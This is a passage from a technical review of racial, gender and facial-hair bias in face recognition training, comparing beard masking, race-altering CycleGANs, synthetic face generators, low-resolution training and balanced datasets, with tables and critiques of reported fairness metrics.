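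2. It finds landmarks on both faces and warps the beard so that its landmarks fall on those of the clean-shaven face.
3. It replaces the pixels inside the warped outline and leaves the rest of the face unchanged.

If x is a pixel of the clean-shaven picture, b the replacement, and M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, the altered pixel is

x′ = M · b + (1 − M) · x

In one version, b comes from the real beard, and in the other it is a random value, which amounts to random erasing confined to the beard area. The researchers tried p at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, altering either only the men's pictures or both the men's and the women's.

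The table gives d-prime between mated and non-mated scores on MORPH. The altered sets are those with p = 0.4 and both sexes altered. Each "gap" row gives the difference between the highest and lowest of the three figures above it.

| Test pairs | All clean-shaven | Half bearded | All bearded | Clean-shaven plus copied beards | Clean-shaven plus random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American, both clean-shaven | 5.17 | 5.18 | 5.12 | 5.10 | 5.31 |
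| African-American, one bearded | 5.29 | 5.36 | 5.19 | 5.38 | 5.43 |
| African-American, both bearded | 5.75 | 6.00 | 5.91 | 5.84 | 5.93 |
| African-American, gap | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Caucasian, both clean-shaven | 5.35 | 5.34 | 5.16 | 5.32 | 5.38 |
| Caucasian, one bearded | 4.76 | 5.00 | 4.52 | 4.90 | 4.96 |
| Caucasian, both bearded | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.50 | 5.43 | 5.51 |
| Caucasian, gap | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

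Adding faces with real beards to the training set improved results on pairs that contain a beard. But among African-American men, pairs with two beards already scored best, so the improvement widened the gap from 0.58 to 0.82. Training without any beards gave a narrower gap only because the resulting model did worse on bearded faces.

Random pixels worked at least as well as copied beards on all six kinds of pair. The beards apparently did not need to be realistic, and most of the benefit came from occasionally hiding the lower face.

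### The same idea on half a million photographs

Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer then moved to CASIA-WebFace, which already contains bearded men. They used 68 landmarks to outline the moustache and beard area on every face and filled it with random values. The best results came from altering faces of both sexes with a probability of 0.2. The table compares that setting and two stronger ones with ordinary training, and gives the standard deviation over five ordinary training runs.

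| Test pairs | Ordinary training | Spread over five runs | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American, both clean-shaven | 6.20 | 0.05 | 6.29 | 6.04 | 5.41 |
| African-American, one bearded | 6.29 | 0.02 | 6.45 | 6.26 | 5.60 |
| African-American, both bearded | 7.10 | 0.02 | 7.19 | 6.97 | 6.27 |
| African-American, gap | 0.90 | | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Caucasian, both clean-shaven | 6.86 | 0.02 | 6.85 | 6.71 | 5.86 |
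| Caucasian, one bearded | 6.11 | 0.09 | 6.20 | 6.07 | 5.26 |
| Caucasian, both bearded | 6.82 | 0.05 | 6.82 | 6.65 | 5.95 |
| Caucasian, gap | 0.75 | | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

At a probability of 0.2, d-prime for African-American faces rose from 6.20 to 6.29 when both pictures were clean-shaven and from 7.10 to 7.19 when both were bearded, so the gap between the two kinds of pair stayed at 0.90. The gap for Caucasian faces fell by 0.10, but this drop came from a single kind of pair, whose d-prime varied by 0.09 between identical runs.

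Chance may also explain some of the gains. The researchers tried 25 combinations of area, sex and probability and give one figure for each. By chance, the best of 25 runs averages about two standard deviations above the mean. For clean-shaven African-American pairs, two standard deviations is 0.10, as large as the whole gain. The gains on the other two kinds of African-American pair, 0.16 and 0.09, are too large to explain this way if the standard deviation of 0.02 is right, though it is a rough estimate from only five runs.

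### Why accuracy rose and the gap stayed

Occasionally hiding the lower face makes the network rely more on the rest of the face, which can help with any pair of photographs. A gap closes only if the weakest pairs gain more than the strongest. For African-American men, the weakest pairs are those in which both faces are clean-shaven, so there was little reason to expect this training to help them most. For Caucasian men, the weakest pairs have a beard in only one picture. The method should help with these pairs, but their gain of 0.09 was no larger than the spread.

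Some of the loss may also be impossible to recover through any training, because a beard covers the outline of the chin, and a network cannot compare that outline between two photographs if only one of them shows it.

A shortage of beards in the training data does not seem to be the cause either. The segmentation program found facial hair in 93,273 of the 490,623 CASIA-WebFace pictures, or 19%. When the researchers replaced all of it with random pixels, leaving almost no real beards in the training data, d-prime on MORPH barely changed. For pairs of African-American faces that both had beards, it was 7.16, compared with 7.10 when the beards were left in the training data.

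At the strongest setting, p = 1.0, the network never saw an uncovered lower face in training, and it became much worse on every kind of pair. The loss was 0.69 to 0.83 for African-American men and 0.85 to 1.00 for Caucasian men, so that area holds a lot of useful information. The gaps hardly changed. One possible explanation is that bearded men in MORPH differ from clean-shaven ones in age or in how recently the police photographed them, and changing the beard area would not remove such differences. Another is that real beards still influenced the scores, because the test pictures showed the lower face. Covering the same area in the test pictures would separate the two explanations.

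#### The moustache

Some parts of the beard area also affect similarity scores more than others. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Facial Hair Area in Face Recognition Across Demographics*, drew facial hair on clean-shaven mugshots. When two Caucasian strangers both received a moustache made of real beard pixels, their similarity score rose about five times as much as when both received a chin beard, although the moustache covered less than half as many pixels. This difference depended on the contrast between hair and skin. When the drawn hair matched the person's skin colour, the largest beard had the largest effect. The role of contrast may explain why real moustaches had a less consistent effect on darker-skinned men.

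The same researchers tried to correct the problem by discarding half of the training pictures without a visible moustache, which raised the share of pictures with one. They report that this cut the difference between facial hairstyles by at least 40%, but only two of the eight averages behind that claim fell that much. For Caucasian men, the reductions were between 16% and 25%. For African-American men, the changes ranged from a fall of 66% to a rise of 151%, because the original differences were below 0.05 in d-prime and small changes became large percentages. The result for Caucasian men is more believable, and it is a modest improvement.

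#### Sunglasses

Altering one region of the face has worked better for sunglasses. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, estimated that 3.8% of the pictures in WebFace4M, a training set of 4 million images, show dark sunglasses. They trained networks on a 500,000-image subset, raising the share of sunglasses pictures from zero to 23%. They then used an app to add sunglasses to photos of people and searched a database for those people. Among Caucasian women, the share of searches that ranked the wrong person first fell by 43% with real sunglasses pictures in training and by 57% with computer-generated ones. The searches correctly identified all the Caucasian men, and accuracy on standard tests stayed the same.

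The falls of 43% and 57% are based on small counts. The test had one search for each of 575 women, and the percentages fit a drop from seven errors to four and to three. The contrast with beards still makes sense, because beards were already common in the training data, while sunglasses were almost absent, so adding them taught the network something new.

### How the beards in a test can create or hide a racial gap

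The CASIA-WebFace results before any alteration also show that a comparison between races depends on facial hair. When both pictures show clean-shaven men, d-prime is 0.66 higher for Caucasian men than for African-American men. When both show bearded men, it is 0.28 higher for African-American men. The same network would therefore appear biased against African-American men if tested only on clean-shaven faces, and against Caucasian men if tested only on bearded ones.

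Most tests mix pictures of men with and without beards. Among the MORPH pictures that Ozturk, Wu and Byowyer could classify, 83% of those of African-American men showed a beard, against 60% of those of Caucasian men. As a rough estimate, if pictures are paired at random and the d-primes are weighted by how often each kind of pair would occur, the average d-prime is nearly 0.4 higher for African-American men. The difference would be a little over 0.2 if Caucasian men wore beards as often as African-American men do. Beard rates differ more between other groups. In the web photographs examined in *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023), over 75% of Asian men's pictures were clean-shaven and under 6% showed a beard running from side to side.

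A test can also magnify the difference in accuracy between races, even with equal numbers of pairs for each, if its pairs are of a kind that is harder to classify for one race. *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) presents Hadrian, a set of MORPH pairs built to be difficult. Each mated pair shows a man once clean-shaven and once with a full beard, and each non-mated pair shows two men with full beards. Hadrian has 1,500 pairs of each kind for African-American men and the same number for Caucasian men. An ArcFace network classified 97.2% of the African-American pairs correctly and 86.3% of the Caucasian pairs, an error rate almost five times as high for Caucasian men. On MORPH pairs chosen without regard to beards or lighting, the same network was 99.8% accurate overall.

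Errors in sorting pictures by facial hair can also distort the results. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, tested a combination of two commercial programs on 100 clean-shaven men of each race. It classified 81 of the Caucasian men as clean-shaven but only 32 of the African-American men, probably because shadows or variation in skin tone were misclassified as stubble. Later studies used better classifiers, but if some clean-shaven men are still labelled as bearded, the results will understate the effect of beards for whichever race is mislabelled more often.

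Beards remain a weak point in newer networks. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, trained networks with random erasing and photometric changes. A network trained on CASIA-WebFace scored 77.8% on Hadrian, against an average of 94.8% on five standard tests. One trained on the 4 million real photographs of WebFace4M scored 87.5% on Hadrian and averaged 97.2% on the standard tests. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (September 2026) still reported lower accuracy on Hadrian than on the standard tests.

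#### Setting the threshold by beard

A system can also account for beards when it compares two pictures. Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of pair, based on how much beard the software found. The ratio of the highest to the lowest FMR fell from 10.8 to 1.8 for African-American men and from 25.9 to 1.3 for Caucasian men. The African-American figure leaves out two of five random splits, in which at least one kind of pair had no false matches. Thresholds based only on beards would not require knowing a person's race, but the researchers set theirs separately for each race, so they did not show that one set would work for everyone.

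### Hair and the gap between men and women

Beards also help explain why women usually have more false matches. Men's facial hair varies, which makes two male strangers look less alike on average, and women don't have this source of variety. Women's hair also tends to cover more of the face. In MORPH, hair most often filled 40% to 50% of the cropped picture for Caucasian women and under 20% for men.

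Bhatta and colleagues removed bald and bearded people from the test and matched each remaining woman's picture with a picture of a man whose hair covered nearly the same area. The table gives the d-prime between men's and women's ArcFace scores. A lower d-prime means a smaller gap.

| MORPH group | Non-mated, before | Non-mated, after | Mated, before | Mated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
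| Caucasian | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |

The matching left only 2,127 pictures of each sex for African-American people and 684 for Caucasian people. To check whether the smaller sample explained the results, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size. For African-American non-mated scores, the gap in these subsets averaged 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so the fall to 0.129 is far beyond chance. The other three results were only 1.6 to 2.1 standard deviations from the random average, so the near-zero gaps in mated scores are much less certain than they look.

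Training a network on equal numbers of men and women did not remove the original gap, which was 0.410 for African-American non-mated scores and 0.375 for mated ones. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) attributes lower accuracy for women to hairstyles, makeup and differences in face size and shape, and treats the amount of visible skin as the main factor. An operator can partly address this without retraining by asking people to move their hair off their face before taking the picture. Women would still have the false matches they avoid in a hairstyle-balanced test at a border gate, where men keep their beards.

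## Training on race-altered and computer-generated faces

Researchers have changed the apparent race of training faces, which alters almost every feature, whereas copying a beard onto a face changes only one region. They have also generated faces of people who do not exist. Unlike masking or erasing, both race alteration and generation can supply more faces from groups that are scarce in the training data.

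### Changing a face's apparent race

A program might turn a photograph of an African man into versions in which he looks Asian, Caucasian and Indian. All four pictures keep his identity label, so the network should learn to recognise him by the features that the change leaves intact. The method also adds people to each group. If a training set has 300 people from each of four groups, the expanded set has 1,200 people with an African appearance, and the network has to learn to tell them all apart.

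No photographs exist of one person in two races, so the program cannot learn from matched examples. CycleGAN, a 2017 method for translating images from one type to another, needs only two unmatched collections of images. To translate between African and Caucasian faces, it trains four networks together. Translator G makes African faces look Caucasian, and translator F does the reverse. Two discriminator networks learn to distinguish the translated pictures from real photographs of the target group, and each translator learns to produce pictures that its discriminator classifies as real.

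With only this contest, G could turn every African face into the same convincing Caucasian face. CycleGAN therefore translates each picture there and back and penalises any difference from the original:

L_cyc = mean |F(G(x)) − x| + mean |G(F(y)) − y|

Here x is a photo of an African face, y is a photo of a Caucasian face, and the bars denote the difference between pixels. The total loss adds λ · L_cyc to the two discriminator losses, and λ sets the weight of the round-trip loss.

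The round trip protects identity only weakly. F must recover x from G(x), but it might do so from faint traces in the pixels even if G(x) looks like somebody else. The loss does not measure whether x and G(x) show the same person.

Changing a face's apparent race without changing its identity is difficult because the shapes of the eyes, nose and lips differ on average between racial groups and also distinguish individuals within a group. An image-translation model that changes only skin colour keeps the person recognisable but leaves most racial cues in place. Reshaping the nose and eyes removes those cues, but the altered face may no longer match its identity label, and the network is then trained to give the same embedding to faces that look like different people.

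### The 2020 experiment

Yucer, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation*, tested the idea on VGGFace2, a dataset of 3.3 million photographs. To add race labels, they ran a race classifier over the photographs, checked by hand the people whose labels were least certain, and removed some who fitted none of RFW's four groups. They then trained a CycleGAN for each of the six pairs of groups, matching men with men and women with women so that translating a face would not change the person's sex.

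They built two training sets. The small one had 300 people from each group, with three altered versions of every photograph. The large one was all of VGGFace2 (8,631 people), plus altered versions of only the non-Caucasian photographs. On the small set they trained a network of about 100 layers with three losses: plain classification (softmax), ArcFace, and CosFace. ArcFace adds a fixed margin to the angle, while CosFace subtracts a fixed margin from the cosine. On the large set they used only ArcFace. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on RFW.

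| Training set and loss | Altered faces | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, softmax | No | 69.10 | 73.70 | 79.25 | 76.78 | 10.15 |
| Small, softmax | Yes | 70.65 | 75.68 | 80.27 | 78.28 | 9.62 |
| Small, CosFace | No | 82.78 | 82.68 | 87.53 | 85.41 | 4.85 |
| Small, CosFace | Yes | 83.22 | 83.23 | 87.95 | 85.77 | 4.73 |
| Small, ArcFace | No | 80.91 | 81.78 | 86.86 | 83.70 | 5.95 |
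| Small, ArcFace | Yes | 81.28 | 82.83 | 85.95 | 84.72 | 4.67 |
| Large, ArcFace | No | 89.45 | 87.61 | 94.71 | 91.21 | 7.10 |
| Large, ArcFace | Yes | 90.10 | 87.73 | 93.72 | 90.50 | 5.99 |

The gap narrowed in all four comparisons. On the small set, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.0 points for every non-Caucasian group. On the large set, it rose by 0.65 points for African faces and 0.12 for Asian faces, but fell by 0.71 for Indian faces and 0.99 for Caucasian faces, so average accuracy fell slightly. In both ArcFace comparisons, most of the narrowing came from worse results on Caucasian faces.

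The gains on the small set may also have little to do with race. The altered copies made that set four times as large, and the Caucasian group also improved with softmax and CosFace. Yucer and colleagues did not compare the race-altered copies with an equal number of copies altered in some other way. They report one result per network, and several of the changes are no larger than the standard error of a group's accuracy, which is 0.4 to 0.6 points with 6,000 pairs.

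Their check on the translated faces shows that changing a face's race conflicts with preserving its identity. The race classifier assigned only 49% of the altered pictures to the intended group, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Training the translators for longer, on more pairs, raised that share but made the face recogniser worse. Yucer and colleagues explain that CycleGAN first changes skin colour, eyes and hair, and then alters the features that identify the person. The translators also tended to fail on poorly lit and turned faces.

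### Generating people who do not exist

Unlike an altered photograph, a computer-generated face of an invented person has no original identity to damage. Developers can also generate equal numbers of faces from each group, but they need to do so deliberately. *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023) found that generators tend to reproduce the demographic mix of their training photographs and may slightly exaggerate its imbalance.

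*VariFace* (Yeung, Teramoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at Sony for making a balanced training set. The method uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains.

1. CLIP, a general model that links images with text, gives every photograph in CASIA-WebFace a race and gender label. Because automatic labels are often wrong for minority groups, the program then finds the most similar faces by embedding and adopts their most common label.
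2. A diffusion model trains on these labels, and the developers request equal numbers of faces for each combination of race and gender.
3. During generation, the program steers each batch towards faces that differ from one another.
4. A filter discards faces that do not match the requested label and pictures of poor quality.
5. A second diffusion model makes more pictures of each remaining person. Its inputs are the person's embedding, an age, and a number that sets how far the pictures may stray from that embedding.

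For the third step, Yeung and colleagues use the Vendi score:

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities between faces in the batch, scaled to add up to 1. If all n faces are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If no face resembles another, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. The score therefore works as a count of the distinct faces in the batch.

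The generated set gave slightly lower accuracy than the real set, CASIA-WebFace, when both had the same number of images. With more images, it beat the real set by 1.0 point on five standard tests and by 3.8 points on RFW, where it reached 93.7%. The RFW figure is an average over four groups, so it does not show whether the gap between them shrank. In *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (2024), networks trained on a balanced set of 5,000 generated people generally beat networks trained on one balanced subset of equal size, made up of real people from a BUPT collection.

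### Why generated faces lag behind real ones

In *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (December 2025), Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues trained the same 100-layer ArcFace design on many sets of generated faces and two sets of real ones. The table gives average accuracy on five standard tests and the share of mated pairs accepted on IJB-C at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. Vidal and colleagues took the VariFace figure from the VariFace paper, which may have used different training.

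| Training set | How the faces were made | Five standard tests | IJB-C pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M | Real photographs | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Arc2Face | Diffusion | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| VariFace | Diffusion | 94.9% | not available |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real photographs | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| DCFace | Diffusion | 92.9% | 83.6% |
| Vec2Face | Decoder that turns embeddings into pictures | 92.7% | 56.2% |
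| DigiFace | 3D computer graphics | 79.4% | 41.2% |
| GANDiffFace | Adversarial network, then diffusion | 78.7% | 0.5% |
| SFace | Adversarial network | 77.1% | 4.6% |

Diffusion models produced the best training faces, and the differences were much larger at the strict threshold than on the standard tests. GANDiffFace was built to be demographically balanced, but a recogniser trained on it rejected nearly every pair of images of the same person on IJB-C. The study gives no results by demographic group.

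*Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review, calls it a milestone that generated sets now outperform CASIA-WebFace, but CASIA-WebFace is small by current standards. Arc2Face, the best generated set in the table, still depends on scraped photographs, because its generator was trained on about 42 million real images from the web.

Wu and colleagues, who built the newer Vec2Face+ generator, looked for the cause of the shortfall. Several generated sets varied as much as CASIA-WebFace in age, pose, brightness and expression. But pictures labelled as the same person often looked like different people, and some differed visibly in gender or race. A recogniser trained on them learns to ignore real differences between people.

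Generated identities are also too dissimilar from one another. Vec2Face+ draws random embeddings and keeps only those with a similarity of at most 0.3 to one another, so its population has no siblings or twins. Of 11 generated training sets, only one produced a recogniser that beat guessing on identical twins, and it was correct 50.2% of the time. Recognisers trained on the real-face datasets CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M scored 54.2% and 64.2%.

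Wu and colleagues also compared eight groups at a single threshold, set to a very lenient overall FMR of 10%. The test set was balanced for pose, image quality and brightness. A network trained on real photographs from CASIA-WebFace accepted between 98.8% and 99.8% of mated pairs in each group, a spread of 1.0 point. A network trained on 10,000 generated people from Vec2Face+ accepted between 82.2% (Asian women) and 94.9% (White women), a spread of 12.7 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that generated training faces increase bias.

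Ratios give the opposite ranking. The highest group FNMR was 3.5 times the lowest with generated faces and 5.5 times with real ones. The ratio for real faces comes from rates of 0.2% and 1.2%, probably 2 and 11 misses out of 900 pairs. The difference between the highest and lowest FNMR is the better measure here, as it usually is for false non-matches.

### SynthFaces and its fairness ranking

The strongest recent claim for balanced generated faces is also based on a ratio. In *SynthFaces* (October 2026), Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues balanced the embeddings before making any pictures. They trained a small model, ID-Flow, on about 50,000 embeddings of real faces, with race, age and gender labels from a classifier. ArcFace embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on a sphere. ID-Flow learns to move a random point across that sphere to a position where a real face with the requested labels could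 lie, and Arc2Face turns the new embedding into pictures.

Asking for every label equally often gave a nearly even mix. Its divergence from a uniform mix was 0.048, where 0 is perfect balance, compared with 0.449 for FFHQ, a widely used collection of real faces. For face recognition, the team generated 500,000 images of about 10,000 people.

They compared the resulting network with one trained on Vec2Face images and one trained on HyperFace images. For each racial group, they divided the group's FNMR by the overall FNMR at the same threshold. They call this ratio SER, although Wang and Deng's SER divides the worst group's error by the best group's. Averaged over five standard tests at an FMR of 0.1%, the worst group's ratio was 1.10 for SynthFaces, 1.28 for HyperFace and 1.53 for Vec2Face, which makes SynthFaces the fairest by this measure. On those tests, where guessing gives 50%, its mean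 accuracy was 76.4%, against 88.4% for HyperFace and 93.5% for Vec2Face.

This version of SER has a lower maximum when accuracy is low, because no group's FNMR can exceed 100% and so its SER cannot exceed 1 divided by the overall FNMR. If a network rejects 90% of all mated pairs, the worst group's SER is only 1.11 even if the network rejects every pair in that group.

Karpukhin and colleagues do not list the overall FNMRs, but their accuracies allow an estimate. If mated and non-mated scores follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy A corresponds to

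d′ = 2 · Φ⁻¹(A),  FNMR at an FMR of 1% = Φ(2.33 − d′)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and d′ is the separation between mated and non-mated scores. The table compares the resulting ceilings with the SERs that the paper gives for an FMR of 1%.

| Test | SynthFaces, estimated FNMR | SynthFaces, highest possible SER | SynthFaces, reported SER | Vec2Face, estimated FNMR | Vec2Face, highest possible SER | Vec2Face, reported SER |
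|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (web photographs) | 35% | 2.9 | 1.48 | 0.5% | over 100 | 1.54 |
| CFP-FP (front against profile) | 87% | 1.15 | 1.13 | 35% | 2.9 | 1.35 |
| AgeDB-30 (30 years apart) | 89% | 1.13 | 1.12 | 19% | 5.2 | 1.67 |
| CALFW (different ages) | 76% | 1.32 | 1.09 | 19% | 5.3 | 1.20 |
| CPLFW (different poses) | 92% | 1.09 | 1.04 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.34 |

On CFP-FP, AgeDB-30 and CPLFW, SynthFaces would have had a lower SER than the one reported for Vec2Face, and so ranked as fairer, even if it had rejected every mated pair from its worst group. Its reported SERs are close to the highest it could have had, so its low accuracy explains much of the ranking.

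The ceiling is less restrictive on LFW, and the two SERs are almost equal. Multiplying each SER by the estimated FNMR implies that the SynthFaces network would miss about half of the mated pairs in its worst group, while the Vec2Face network would miss fewer than 1%.

Small groups have the opposite effect, inflating the SER of accurate networks. Some racial groups supply under 1% of the pairs in these tests, or fewer than 30 mated pairs out of 3,000. If the overall FNMR is 0.5%, one false non-match among 30 mated pairs gives a group an SER of about 7.

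Karpukhin and colleagues also tested on BFW, where the groups are equal in size. SynthFaces had the smallest accuracy gap between groups, 4.3 points against 6.8 for HyperFace and 8.7 for Vec2Face, and an SER of 1.01 at an FMR of 0.1%. But accuracy gaps also shrink when accuracy for every group nears chance, and an SER near 1 can mean that the model treats groups equally or that it rejects almost every pair. Without FNMRs for BFW, it is impossible to tell which explanation is correct.

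These results don't show that balancing failed, because the three networks also differ in design and training. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the balanced data in one passage and to an earlier stage of training in another. ID-Flow can produce either an even or an uneven mix, so training the same network design on each and reporting every group's FNMR and FMR would isolate the effect of balance.

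### Low-resolution copies of real faces

Computers can also generate training pictures by degrading real ones, which might help with the CCTV images on which group differences are clearest. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (August 2026), Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues shrank 4 million web photographs to widths between 7 and 56 pixels, enlarged them to 112 pixels, and trained a recogniser small enough for a phone on the blurred results.

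Training at 56 pixels raised accuracy on ordinary test photographs and on TinyFace, a collection of real low-resolution faces. On TinyFace, mean average precision, which measures how highly a search ranks the right person, rose from 52.6 to 54.7. Training at 28 pixels gave the best results on artificially shrunken test faces but lowered the TinyFace score to 49.3. Using a network to reconstruct a sharp face from a small one did even worse. When used alone to preprocess images for a larger recogniser, this method cut the share of TinyFace searches that ranked the right person first from 71.1% to 52.2%. The network may add details that the person doesn't have, and changing a face's race carries the same risk.

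Luevano and colleagues then measured FMRs on RFW, using the threshold that gave each network an FMR of 1% on IJB-C. The table gives FMRs in per cent. The Gini coefficient is the version with a maximum of 0.75 for four groups.

| Test images | Training images | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | Full size | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Full size | 56 pixels | 1.10 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
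| Full size | 28 pixels | 1.37 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 56 pixels | Full size | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 56 pixels | 56 pixels | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 56 pixels | 28 pixels | 1.31 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 28 pixels | Full size | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 28 pixels | 56 pixels | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 28 pixels | 28 pixels | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

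The Gini coefficient fell in three of the six comparisons with ordinary training, rose in two and stayed the same in one. Luevano and colleagues conclude that the gains in accuracy did not reduce bias. But African and Indian faces had more false matches after low-resolution training in all six comparisons, while Caucasian faces never had more than about two in 3,000 pairs. On full-size images, false matches between African faces rose from about 22 to 33 in one comparison and 41 in another. A network trained on blurred faces may rely less on the fine detail that distinguishes strangers in the groups whose embeddings lie closest together, though the study did not test this.

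Luevano and colleagues left out the results at 14 and 7 pixels because the overall FNMR was above 90%, too high for a meaningful comparison between groups. By that rule, three of the five SynthFaces results at an FMR of 0.1%, those on CFP-FP, AgeDB-30 and CPLFW, would probably be excluded too. The bell-curve estimate puts their overall FNMR above 95%, though this is slightly too high for the first two, whose reported SERs imply at most 94% and 95%.

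### When a generator makes a group look alike

A set of generated faces can include equal numbers of people from each group but have less variety in some groups. Karpukhin and colleagues found that near-duplicates among their 28,000 generated identities were concentrated in combinations of labels that were rare in ID-Flow's training data, such as uncommon race or age groups. Geradts had the same problem with the West African faces in his synthetic test set.

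Asking a general image generator for demographic balance can make its faces more alike. Karpukhin and colleagues used the Flux.2 model to generate 1,000 faces from a generic prompt and 1,000 from prompts that cycled through demographic groups. The balanced prompts gave a much more even mix, but the average distance between a face and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.257 to 0.201. The average for ID-Flow's faces was 0.751.

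Generated identities that look alike within one group would harm a recogniser. Suppose a generator gives 1,000 Indian identities only 300 clearly different faces. The loss still trains the network to give each of the 1,000 labels a separate direction, so the network has to separate near-identical faces by whatever differs between them, such as the background or traces left by the generator. Those cues are useless on real photographs. Because the network has trained on fewer real differences between Indian faces than the number of identities suggests, it would probably give photographs of different Indian people similarity scores that are too high, causing more false matches.

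The opposite fault, putting pictures of different-looking people under one label, also leads to false matches, because the network learns to ignore the differences between them. If a generator preserves identity less well for groups that are less common in its training data, those groups would be affected most.

Deleting the duplicates cut the number of SynthFaces identities to about 15,000 and made their age mix less even, with the divergence from a uniform mix rising from 0.0001 to 0.12. Filtering also relies on a recogniser to judge which faces are too similar. If that recogniser already gives pairs of Asian strangers higher similarity scores than pairs of Caucasian strangers, a single cut-off will discard more Asian people who are distinct, and the new recogniser will inherit part of the old one's bias. Developers could check for this before training by using several recognisers, trained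 on different data, to compare for each group how close generated people and real people are to their nearest neighbours.

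## Remedies that leave the training photographs unchanged

Developers can also try to reduce bias without altering the photographs, by choosing which ones to train on, changing the loss function, or correcting the scores of a finished network. Masking, erasing and generating faces are worth the trouble only if they do better than these alternatives.

### Balancing the training set

The obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of people from each group. *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (Kolla and Savadamuthu, 2022) trained the same 50-layer network on every combination of the four groups in BUPT-Balancedface, and on MS1MV3, a version of the much larger and mostly Caucasian MS1M. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on RFW for some of these networks, with a separate threshold for each group.

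| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups, balanced | 94.85 | 94.37 | 96.97 | 95.48 | 1.13 |
| No African faces | 83.05 | 93.30 | 96.03 | 94.23 | 5.85 |
| No Caucasian faces | 93.57 | 93.92 | 92.08 | 94.72 | 1.10 |
| Only African faces | 89.83 | 78.75 | 86.77 | 86.15 | 4.70 |
| Only Asian faces | 71.32 | 89.23 | 81.22 | 79.73 | 7.34 |
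| MS1MV3 | 96.75 | 96.42 | 99.02 | 97.32 | 1.16 |

Accuracy on a group falls most when that group is left out of training. Without African faces, accuracy on African pairs fell by almost 12 points, and *Frequency Matters* reports a similar fall with another network, from 92.92% to 80.25%. Training on equal numbers from each group still left the network 2.6 points more accurate on Caucasian faces than on Asian ones. Training without Caucasian faces gave the smallest standard deviation between groups, but it made the network worse for every group and lowered accuracy on Caucasian faces by 4.9 points.

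The size of the training set mattered more than its balance. MS1MV3 gave higher accuracy than the balanced set for every group, with almost the same standard deviation. However, the ratio of the worst group's error to the best group's was lower with the balanced set, at 1.9 compared with 3.7 for MS1MV3.

Training on equal numbers of photographs from each group can fail to remove bias because the photographs differ between groups. Kolla and Savadamuthu used software to score the image quality of the training faces, and African faces averaged 71.6, against 66.6 for Asian faces. They note that the software may itself be biased. Wang and Deng found that faces in some groups also lie closer together in the embedding space. Those groups may therefore need more training examples to reach the same accuracy.

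#### Training sets with more African faces

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tested whether an uneven mix of groups could do better than a balanced one. They built 89 training sets from BUPT-Balancedface, each with 18 photographs of each of 5,000 people, and varied only the shares of the four groups. The table gives the accuracy of ArcFace networks on RFW and its variance (the square of the standard deviation).

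| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.68 | 71.70 | 80.68 | 75.25 | 74.83 | 13.53 |
| 30% African, 23.3% each of the others | 73.00 | 71.77 | 79.32 | 75.15 | 74.81 | 8.24 |
| 40% African, 20% each of the others | 74.53 | 71.85 | 80.33 | 75.57 | 75.57 | 9.40 |
| 30% Caucasian, 23.3% each of the others | 71.88 | 71.62 | 80.00 | 75.00 | 74.62 | 11.40 |
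| 40% Caucasian, 20% each of the others | 71.55 | 71.28 | 81.37 | 74.78 | 74.75 | 16.51 |

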